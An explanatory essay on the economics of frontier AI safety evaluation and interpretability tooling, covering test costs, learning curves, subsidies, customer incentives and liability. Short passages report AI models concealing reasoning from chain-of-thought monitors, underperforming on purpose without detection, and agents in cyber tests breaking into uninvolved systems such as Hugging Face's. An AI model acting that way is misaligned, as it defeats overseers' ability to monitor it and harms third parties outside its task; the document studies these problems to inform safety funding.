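# Costs and incentives for frontier AI safety evaluation and interpretability tooling

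## What is bought, and the economic terms for it

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. People who build, buy or regulate them want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether the safeguards around it hold. Two kinds of product help answer these questions. A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. An interpretability tool is software, or a small trained component, that relates a model's internal activity to something a person can understand or check. Both require skilled people, computing power and access to the model. Much of the benefit goes to people who pay for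 none of it, which is why there is a dispute over who should pay.

### One test, from threat to release

OpenAI's cyber testing of Astra in the summer of 2026 shows what an evaluation delivers. Such work starts with a threat and turns to a model later. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers and outside experts first work out how severe harm could occur, then which abilities would make it more likely. Developers usually set out those abilities in advance as capability thresholds. Nine of the twelve company policies surveyed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, contain such thresholds.

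OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in its training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. On this set, Astra got its own code to run far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying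 machine, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

I would put more weight on those last results than on the 100 percent, since they resemble what the threshold describes.

Astra's skill with unknown flaws in protected software matched the threshold's first condition, and OpenAI declared the threshold met. Its policy then required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and when it released Astra in September, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The evaluation therefore provided a judgement, supported by the scores, whose consequences had been set in advance.

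### Reading the inside of a model

Those tests all examined Astra's behaviour. Interpretability tools work on the numbers inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). One of the simplest tools is a classifier that takes these lists as input. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its defences against cyber misuse with GPT-5.6.

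To build such a classifier, engineers usually collect conversations, label each as misuse or legitimate work, run them through the model and save the activations. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the sum w·h + b is high for misuse and low for everything else, where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. In use, software computes this sum while the model works and, if it exceeds a chosen cut-off, blocks the answer or calls for a closer check.

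A linear probe warns the buyer of possible misuse but does not explain the warning. It costs little to run because the model computes its activations anyway. A high weighted sum of those activations means that the model's internal state resembles its state in the labelled cases of misuse, and the resemblance may come from something incidental, such as technical vocabulary that attackers and defenders share. The weights also fit only one model, so engineers must refit and recheck them for the next. More ambitious tools aim to identify the concepts a model uses or the steps by which it reaches an answer, but they cost much more.

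Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, is an easier way to check on it, but this method may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought had become more important. Interpretability tools are an obvious candidate, but the need for them isn't evidence that they work.

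### Who does the checking

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, built some of the tasks, judged the results and made the decision. Developers still do much of the safety testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Insiders have the best access and can test during training, but they work for a company with a launch date to meet.

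In a third-party evaluation, an organisation that did not develop the model tests it and contributes evidence, but the developer still decides whether to release it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, but it cited the model's large overall increase in capabilities, not AISI's test.

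A full audit covers the company as well as its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor might examine matters that no test of a model can settle, such as how the company guards a model against theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, and how managers reach safety decisions.

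Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible. They expect costs to rise with each level.

### What goes into the work

The first thing evaluators buy is specialist labour. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, a simulated network much harder to attack than The Last Ones, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Tests for biological risk need different experts, and few people know both a dangerous field and AI testing well.

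The amount of computing power used in an evaluation affects the scores as well as the cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual, using five runs per task and up to 100 million tokens per run. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A low score on a test with a small token budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

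Some tests need human participants. To find out whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task, researchers compare how well one group with access to the model and another without it perform a safe substitute for the task. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run one for every model. Cyber tests may also need people to act as defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that using human defenders makes a test much more complex and expensive, and that the result then depends partly on the defenders' skill.

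Dangerous tests also need secure facilities. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the work AISI did before resuming them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests.

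Money alone cannot secure the remaining two inputs, model access and time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its release. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, 20 or more are often necessary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

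### Fixed cost, marginal cost and learning

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on it cost $168. The months of building are a fixed cost, which the evaluator pays once however often it uses the test. The marginal cost, which is the cost of testing one more model, includes the run, any repeat runs, and the staff who supervise them and interpret the results.

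If F is the fixed cost, m the marginal cost and N the number of models tested, the average cost per model is F/N + m. For example, a hypothetical suite that costs $500,000 to build and $2,000 per model to use would cost $502,000 for one model but an average of $52,000 per model for ten. Reuse lowers the average cost of human trials less, because each new model has to be tested with new participants. An activation classifier has a fixed cost for each model it monitors and a very small marginal cost for each conversation it processes.

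Reusing a test helps only while it stays informative. Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that AISI had built a series of harder ranges since April. Testing the strongest models therefore means paying the fixed cost of a new range repeatedly. The solved range can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and AISI plans to try other companies' models on it.

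Costs can also fall because people get better at the work. The learning curve, a rule of thumb from manufacturing, expresses this as

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, n is cumulative output, C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the share by which cost falls at each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). At a rate of 20 percent, 2^(−b) equals 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000,000, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. The savings then thin out, because each doubling takes more units than the one before: cost falls to a tenth of its starting level only at about the 1,280th unit.

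This saving differs from the saving from reuse, where ten models tested on one cyber range share a single fixed cost. The learning curve concerns whether the tenth range costs less to build than the first. It assumes that the two ranges are much the same product, which is doubtful when each new range has to be harder than the last.

### Who gets the benefit

If a developer skips a test and its model later helps an intruder get into a hospital's network, the developer saves money and the hospital bears the loss. A spillover is a cost or benefit that reaches people who did not choose or pay for it. Economists call it an externality when whoever made the decision neither pays for the cost nor is paid for the benefit.

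Testing itself has positive and negative spillovers. Astra used two previously unknown software flaws during its evaluation. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, and a fix would protect every user. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a different cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. AISI's published finding on Mythos Preview fits this definition well, because any network owner can act on it, including those who did not help fund it. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because each beneficiary can wait for somebody else to pay.

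Tests fit these economic terms less well. Once their tasks circulate, later models may train on them, which is why OpenAI did not rely on a perfect ExploitBench score. Keeping a test secret makes it useful for longer, but stops outsiders from using it or checking its quality.

These features of the work lead people to different conclusions about funding it. Some think governments should subsidise evaluation and interpretability because so much of the benefit goes to the public. Others think developers, their customers and their insurers should pay, because they profit from the models or take on the risk. A third group would start with common standards, so that evaluators need not build and negotiate everything afresh. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes early steps towards such standards. Sceptics reply that more spending would provide little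 assurance while test results remain a poor guide to how models behave outside the test.

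## The case for public subsidy

Supporters of subsidy argue that developers may skip worthwhile safety tests because they bear only part of the harm the tests would prevent. Suppose a test costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm, of which only $6 million would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that considers only its own costs would skip the test, although society as a whole would gain $20 million from it. A public payment of slightly more than $4 million would give the developer a financial reason to run it.

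Competition can widen the gap. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that a developer that doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster may move money from safety to performance to improve its chance of being first. The economist Charles Jones sees "huge externalities" in what AI companies do. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he says that leaving them alone is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

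The knowledge that safety work produces adds to the problem. If one company publishes a better way to catch a model that underperforms on purpose, its rivals can use the method for free. Secrecy only partly prevents this. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing research, observes that merely knowing something can be done is an important step towards finding out how. But the Council warns against reading too much into the term "public good", since private firms can supply such goods and governments can pay for them without producing them.

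A tax or a liability rule could also make the developer in the example run its test, so the argument so far does not favour a subsidy over either. Jensen and colleagues cite one argument for subsidy from earlier modelling by Han and colleagues. In that modelling, punishing unsafe development and rewarding safe development can each reduce risk under certain conditions, but only punishment can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

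### How much safety could be worth

Jones asks how much of its income a society should give up to lower a one-time risk of extinction from AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per capita.

In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The optimal share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in about a third of the runs.

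Those zeros matter for evaluation and interpretability. In Jones's model it is best to spend nothing when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the risk arrives, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is well worth it. If the money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and even the first dollar would buy too little safety to justify itself.

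Jones draws ξ uniformly from between 0 and 0.99 in his simulations rather than measuring it, which is quite optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. His figure also covers every way of reducing the risk. An evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result, so its ξ depends on rules and decisions outside the test.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large number by a different method. They find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even with the relevant probabilities in their model at 1 percent. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they compare a risky AI with one that the payment makes certain to turn out well, so their figure measures the value of complete safety. "Colossal" is hard to defend without an estimate of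 how much safety the next billion dollars would buy.

### Early buyers and later costs

Subsidising evaluations now may also make them cheap enough to need no subsidy later. This argument doesn't depend on the value assigned to a life.

Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the non-profit lab Transluce, explains the idea behind the lab in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*. He thinks technology has repeatedly changed what governments and companies do by making a problem measurable or good behaviour cheap. As manufacturers produced more solar panels, costs fell until clean power could beat other sources on price. Subsidised depots showed that people would buy pasteurised milk, then commercial investment brought the cost down, and compulsory standards followed.

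Steinhardt hopes for something similar with agent evaluations, which test a model over many steps. METR often spends person-months on one suite because it has to measure how people perform on the tasks, run many trials and read the results by hand. Transluce builds a tool called Docent to speed up this analysis. Steinhardt reports that Docent has cut costs and improved quality across many customers and problems, but he gives no figures and is describing his own lab's product.

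In his post, he asks engineers to build such tools but does not ask governments to pay for them. Advocates of subsidy take the comparison further, arguing that somebody has to pay for the expensive early versions, as German subsidies once did for solar panels. His account of the market supports their case. Most customers today want tests for toxic language, false statements and legal compliance, while demand for tests of deception or complex agent behaviour is only starting to appear.

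The economic case for subsidy goes back to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper on learning by doing. As Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, growth models of the time assumed that technology improved as the years passed. Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to change. He made progress depend on experience instead. One of his starting points was the engineer T. P. Wright's finding that the labour needed for the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N^(−1/3), a learning rate of about 21 percent. In Arrow's model, a firm that invests also adds to the experience that later firms draw on, but it can't charge them for this, so it invests less than would be best for everyone.

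An invented example shows what a subsidy might have to cover. The first evaluation suite costs $1,000,000, buyers will pay $600,000 for each suite, and all evaluators learn from one another's work. The table gives costs in thousands of dollars at two learning rates.

| Suite | Cost at 20% | Shortfall at 20% | Cost at 5% | Shortfall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 950 | 350 |
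| 3 | 702 | 102 | 922 | 322 |
| 4 | 640 | 40 | 903 | 303 |
| 5 | 596 | none | 888 | 288 |

At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost per suite drops below the buyers' price of $600,000 at the fifth suite. A subsidy of about $742,000 covers the gap for the first four, and by the thirteenth suite the total savings relative to that price exceed the subsidy. At 5 percent, cost takes roughly 1,000 suites to reach the same price, more than most people expect to need, and the subsidy grows to about $47 million.

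The case for a learning subsidy is strongest when an evaluator's knowledge spreads to its rivals. An evaluator that could keep what it learned and go on charging $600,000 would recover its early losses by the thirteenth suite, and it might borrow to cover them until then. But if its methods spread, rivals can enter at the fifth suite with none of those losses and undercut it.

Secrecy makes the subsidy less necessary but more expensive. Suppose four evaluators take turns building suites and share nothing. Each loses money on its own first four, so the first 16 suites all lose money and the total shortfall rises to about $2.97 million. The seventeenth suite is the first to cost less than $600,000. A government that pays for learning should therefore require evaluators to publish their methods, or at least to share them with other evaluators where publication would help attackers.

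Experience can also fade. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that the simple learning curve did not fit production data for the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Benkard's explanation is that a firm's experience loses value over time and only partly carries over to the next generation of an aircraft. Suppose, in the invented example, that a new generation of models makes half of the experience from the first four suites useless. The next suite would then cost about $702,000, the same as the third, and the subsidy would have to resume.

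Products also differ in how far their costs can fall. *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, a discussion of research on low-carbon energy, contrasts solar panels with nuclear plants. A solar panel is a simple, standard product, so an improvement made anywhere soon reaches every factory. A nuclear plant takes about ten years to build, its parts depend heavily on one another, and its design varies with the site and with changing safety rules. US nuclear power has become more expensive in recent decades, and subsidising more plants probably wouldn't reverse that.

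Software for running evaluations and sorting through transcripts can serve many test suites with few changes, which makes it the better candidate for a learning subsidy. A secure cyber range is closer to the nuclear plant. Specialists design it for a particular threat, and it soon has to be replaced with a harder one. But a range takes months to build, rather than the plant's ten years, so evaluators get frequent chances to learn.

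### Paying developers who are racing each other

A subsidy can go to outside evaluators or to the developers themselves. Jensen and colleagues show why help for developers can backfire. In their model each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power the developer puts into performance and safety. Performance is p, and s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so an s of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at performance and safety work, while α and β set how quickly the results of each grow with computing power. θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

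Jensen and colleagues model a race in which each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. A disaster wipes out the winner's reward and imposes a further loss on every developer. They used a computer to find each Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power for all of them lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Doubling both X_p and X_s multiplies s, the odds of avoiding a disaster, by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, those odds fall by about 16 percent, even though the developer has doubled its safety work. With θ at 0.5, they rise by about 19 percent. Nobody knows θ for frontier AI, so a general discount on computing power could either raise or lower safety.

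A large enough subsidy to a single developer leaves its rivals unable to compete, so the recipient can stop chasing performance and spend on safety, and the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. This result assumes that the prize for winning the race stays the same however capable the winning system is, which is doubtful for a product whose value depends on its capability. Such a subsidy also requires a government to create something close to a monopoly.

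Smaller payments to one developer have less predictable effects. Jensen and colleagues tried halving the price of computing power for one of two developers, where one was twice as productive as the other at improving performance. When θ was fairly high, helping only the more productive developer gave the safest outcome, because its larger lead relieved the pressure on it. When θ was higher still, no subsidy at all was safest. Helping the more cautious developer can also fail to improve safety, because its rival may cut corners to keep up and the cautious developer's extra safety spending may not make up for that.

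These results come from a simplified model of a race in which developers cannot leave and new ones cannot enter. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at many chosen parameter values but did not prove them. More importantly for evaluation funding, the subsidy in the model lowers the price of computing power that developers can use for any purpose. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen describes simple price changes as not especially promising and expects more from discounts for developers that pass a safety audit, which the team had not yet modelled. Paying independent evaluators also avoids lowering the price of performance, although developers might respond by doing less testing of their own.

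### Whether the need for money will pass

A learning subsidy is supposed to end. Whether it can depends partly on how the cost of safety changes as AI becomes more capable.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer that wants to keep safety (s) constant as performance grows must increase the computing power it spends on safety (X_s) in proportion to X_p^(θβ/α), where X_p is the computing power it spends on performance. Safety's share of the developer's computing power grows if θ exceeds α/β and shrinks if θ is below α/β.

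Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI risk, allows for more complicated paths. He plots the total investment in safety that a technology requires at each level of capability against the total investment in capability. The ratio of the first to the second is the safety tax. For some problems the tax fades after a breakthrough, as when error-correcting codes let engineers deal with noisy signals at trivial cost. Computer security needs continuing investment because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many problems fall in between, with a costly peak and then a smaller permanent expense. Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

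If he is right, governments should prepare to spend heavily for a period and could spend less later. Cyber evaluation looks more like a permanent expense, because evaluators must keep replacing solved ranges with harder ones. Activation classifiers do not carry over from one model to the next, but an interpretability method that did could permanently lower the tax.

Another reason to spend early, which holds even if costs never fall, is that safety knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers while AI advances rapidly. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent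 in another. Both starting figures are assumptions, as is the rate at which safety research works, so the advice about timing is more reliable than the size of the reductions.

### Ways of paying

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. Grants would be the obvious way to spend it, because they suit work that has no customers and an uncertain result, such as testing whether an interpretability method works. The funder pays whether or not the work succeeds, so the value of grants depends heavily on who chooses the projects and whether anyone checks the results.

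An evaluator that can't afford large token budgets may underestimate how dangerous a model is. Computing credits could fix that, but evaluators would still need to find specialists and get access from developers.

Most proposals for reserving computing power would make developers provide it. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's proposal for a minimum share for transparent safety research, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. Gan also cites Bengio and colleagues, who ask for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A public credit could fund the same kind of work at taxpayers' expense. Jensen's suggested audit discount would use public money to reward conduct, and it would depend heavily on the quality of the audit.

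A tax credit lets each company decide what to test, which makes sense if the company knows its model best. It gives little to non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, which have no profits to tax, unless the government pays the credit out in cash. It also gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary development as safety work. Tax officials would struggle to catch this because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and legitimate safety work can advance capabilities.

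Prizes pay only for success. They fit problems with a checkable answer, such as finding a hidden behaviour that the organisers planted in a model. But a small team may not be able to finance its entry, and losing teams go unpaid even when their work is useful.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets a stated standard. In the invented example, a government could promise to pay the full cost of the first four suites, with buyers paying from the fifth onward. Of these forms, an advance commitment is closest to the solar precedent because it creates demand. The standard is hard to write, however. If the contract describes a test too precisely, the government could be obliged to buy one that the latest models solve at once. It would be safer to specify what the suite must do, such as distinguish models that can attack a defended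 network from those that cannot, and to let independent experts judge whether it does.

### Would the money add anything?

The most direct objection to subsidy is that governments would pay for work companies would do anyway. OpenAI built its V8 test set for its own purposes, so public money might have added nothing.

A subsidy can pay for testing that a developer would have done anyway. Suppose a developer already spends $10 million a year on safety testing, and a 20 percent tax credit persuades it to spend $11 million. The treasury pays $2.2 million for $1 million of extra testing. A credit only for spending above the previous year's level would cost $200,000, though a company could then hold back its spending in one year to claim more in the next. Supporters can reasonably reply that this is a reason to choose recipients carefully. Private buyers are less likely to pay for a shared test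 of deception or a replication of another lab's interpretability result.

Public grants can also displace a company's own spending. If a grant pays for safety tests that a developer had already budgeted for, the developer can spend that money on training a stronger model. Jensen and colleagues recognise a version of this problem with computing power, which serves safety and performance equally well. A funder can ask for a minimum level of private spending, but it will struggle to establish what the company would have spent without the grant.

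Scarce inputs limit what a larger budget can buy in the short run. Few people are qualified to test for biological risk, so a sudden increase in grants could raise their pay faster than their number. Computing power may be just as scarce. Gan reports that Anthropic has said demand for it has historically exceeded supply. To run safety tests, a developer short of chips has to take them from customers or capability research, no matter who pays for the tests. Funding the training of evaluators would relieve part of the shortage, but slowly.

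A learning subsidy carries the further risk that costs never fall. The government can limit that risk by committing to only a few suites. In the invented example, the fourth suite costs $640,000 if the learning rate is 20 percent and about $903,000 if it is 5 percent. By then the government has covered about $742,000 of losses at the 20 percent rate and $1.37 million at the 5 percent rate. If it stops there at the 5 percent rate, it avoids most of the $47 million. To judge whether costs are falling, it needs evaluators to disclose their costs and the four suites to be about equally difficult. If the later suites are harder, flat costs could hide real learning, and the government might stop too soon.

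## The case for making developers, customers and insurers pay

Most taxpayers have no say in what a frontier developer builds and no share in its profits. Opponents of subsidy conclude that whoever creates a risk, or makes money from it, should pay to have it examined. In the earlier example, a developer skips a $10 million test because most of the $30 million of harm the test would prevent falls on other people. If a law made the developer pay for all of that harm, it would run the test without a subsidy. The government would not have to work out which tests the company would have run anyway, and the model's users would pay for testing through its price.

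Customers could have a similar effect without any new law. A hospital or bank that expects to be harmed by its AI system's mistakes has a reason to pay more for a safer one. How much safety work this funds depends on how customers and developers bargain.

### What customers will pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that use it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When it does, the agency, not the provider, loses money or reputation.

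The provider moves first and decides how much to invest in safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee. Next, the firms decide how much safety training to add with their own data, and finally they decide how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's own task, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data grows. With perfect training, the cost would be a. The rest is the cost of having too little safety data, and b sets its size.

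Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last move. A firm adds safety data until one more example costs as much as it saves, which gives it a target for the total:

K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its unit cost, and λ is the price of one more example. If the provider's work is worth less than K to the firm, the firm makes up the difference; otherwise it adds nothing. Up to K, the provider's safety work therefore replaces the firms' work and leaves the total unchanged.

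Because the firms compete, each sets a higher target for safety training than would suit the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which raises its own profit but does little for the industry's. With four firms, a β of 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 41 percent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

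That isn't necessarily too much for everyone else. Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from the product to the industry's profit. By that measure, the same four firms aim about 6 percent too low, and firms would aim too high only if there were eight or more of them. The measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Including it could raise or lower the best level of training, because a safer model attracts more use, and some accidents happen however well the model is trained.

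The provider pays for its safety training before it bargains with the firms, and then has to share the gain with them. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, do some safety training of their own, and leave the provider a share φ of the gain from using its model. The provider then invests only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter as much. The firms would be willing to pay for more safety training as a group, but each negotiates with the provider alone.

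The provider has more reason to invest when there are more firms, since they all benefit from the investment and pay fees. But competition among more firms also lowers each firm's profits, which gives each less reason to invest. Stronger competition therefore does not reliably produce a safer model.

In Tsoy's game, the firms know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate the fee. Real customers usually don't, and they can't reward a safer model if they can't tell that it is safer, so they have a reason to pay for evaluations or to insist that the developer does.

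Tsoy's model supports paying for only some evaluations, because it covers ordinary errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophe. A travel agency may pay to avoid embarrassing its customers, but it gains little by paying to stop a stranger from using the same AI model to make a weapon. Tsoy also assumes that no firm gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive the others out of business, which may not be true of the most capable systems.

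### Fines, audits, minimum levels and subsidies

Tsoy compares several ways for a regulator to increase safety training. The table shows what each one does in the model.

| Measure | Total safety training | Profits | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | No |
| Minimum level for each firm's finished model | Rises if the minimum exceeds what firms already choose | Can rise or fall | Enforcement only |
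| Audit that holds the provider to a minimum | Rises only if the provider's work alone must exceed the current total | Can rise if the minimum is moderate | Enforcement only |
| Subsidy to the firms | Rises if the firms are already investing | Rise | Yes |
| Subsidy to the provider | Rises if the firms are not investing | Rise | Yes |

The two subsidies show why it matters who receives the money. While firms are training the model themselves, a subsidy to the provider mostly replaces work the firms would have done. It can still save money, because one round of training by the provider serves every firm. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of this subsidy by taxing the companies involved. The industry would then pay for much of the subsidy.

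A strict minimum can backfire if it leads firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to make everyone comply. It is still very much disputed whether an audit can establish how safe a frontier model is, so the table is a better guide to who would bear the cost than to how much safety an audit would bring.

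### Computing power from customers or from research

Safety work also uses computing power, which developers have to take from customers or from capability research. Gan models a single AI company to examine which of the two should lose chips when safety research needs more.

The company starts by putting 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. At full speed, it takes the company 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, and the danger grows along the way. A regulator wants to reduce that danger but limits the total service customers may lose, in the main case to 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months.

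Giving safety research some of the customers' chips doesn't delay stronger models. Taking the chips from capability research instead leaves customers with their share, but it delays both better models and the release of the chips that capability research will no longer need once its work is finished. The delay also gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new capability appears. Gan compares the two sources at a point where safety research already has about 15 percent of the chips and customers have 35. At that point, moving one more percentage point from capability research delays the finish by 0.11 months and reduces the danger 25 percent more than moving it from customers.

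Whether that extra reduction justifies the delay depends on who can use the freed chips afterwards. If customers can use all of them, their share rises to 95 percent at the finish, so they lose less overall by giving up some chips now than by waiting longer. If customers can use none of them, they lose little from the delay, and capability research should give up the chips instead. The two sources are equally good when customers would have 63.5 percent of the chips after the finish.

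The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumptions, including the starting split of chips. If extra service loses its value to customers faster than in the main case, the threshold rises to 240 percent, so capability research should give up the chips whatever happens afterwards. If it loses its value more slowly, the threshold falls to 43 percent. Capability research should also give up chips, regardless of later use, if it starts with more than 64 percent of the total.

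Anthropic may be over that line. Gan infers from the company's registration statement that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should find extra computing power for safety by slowing capability work. The conclusion is tentative because the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use.

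Gan assumes a 75 percent starting risk of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce that risk to 40 percent. The 63.5 percent threshold is the same if the starting risk is 25 percent or 5 percent, so the choice between the two sources does not depend on accepting the 75 percent figure.

The model covers all kinds of safety research and measures it by how much it lowers the danger, so it doesn't determine how much of the extra computing power should go to evaluations or interpretability tools. Customers in the model get less service, but because the model contains no prices, who bears the cost in dollars remains open.

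### Courts and insurers

A model could harm people who are not customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no chance to bargain for more safety before OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Liability law lets such victims sue afterwards, and the prospect of being sued gives developers a reason to test.

Congress is considering bills that would strengthen this incentive. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two of them. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would both let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

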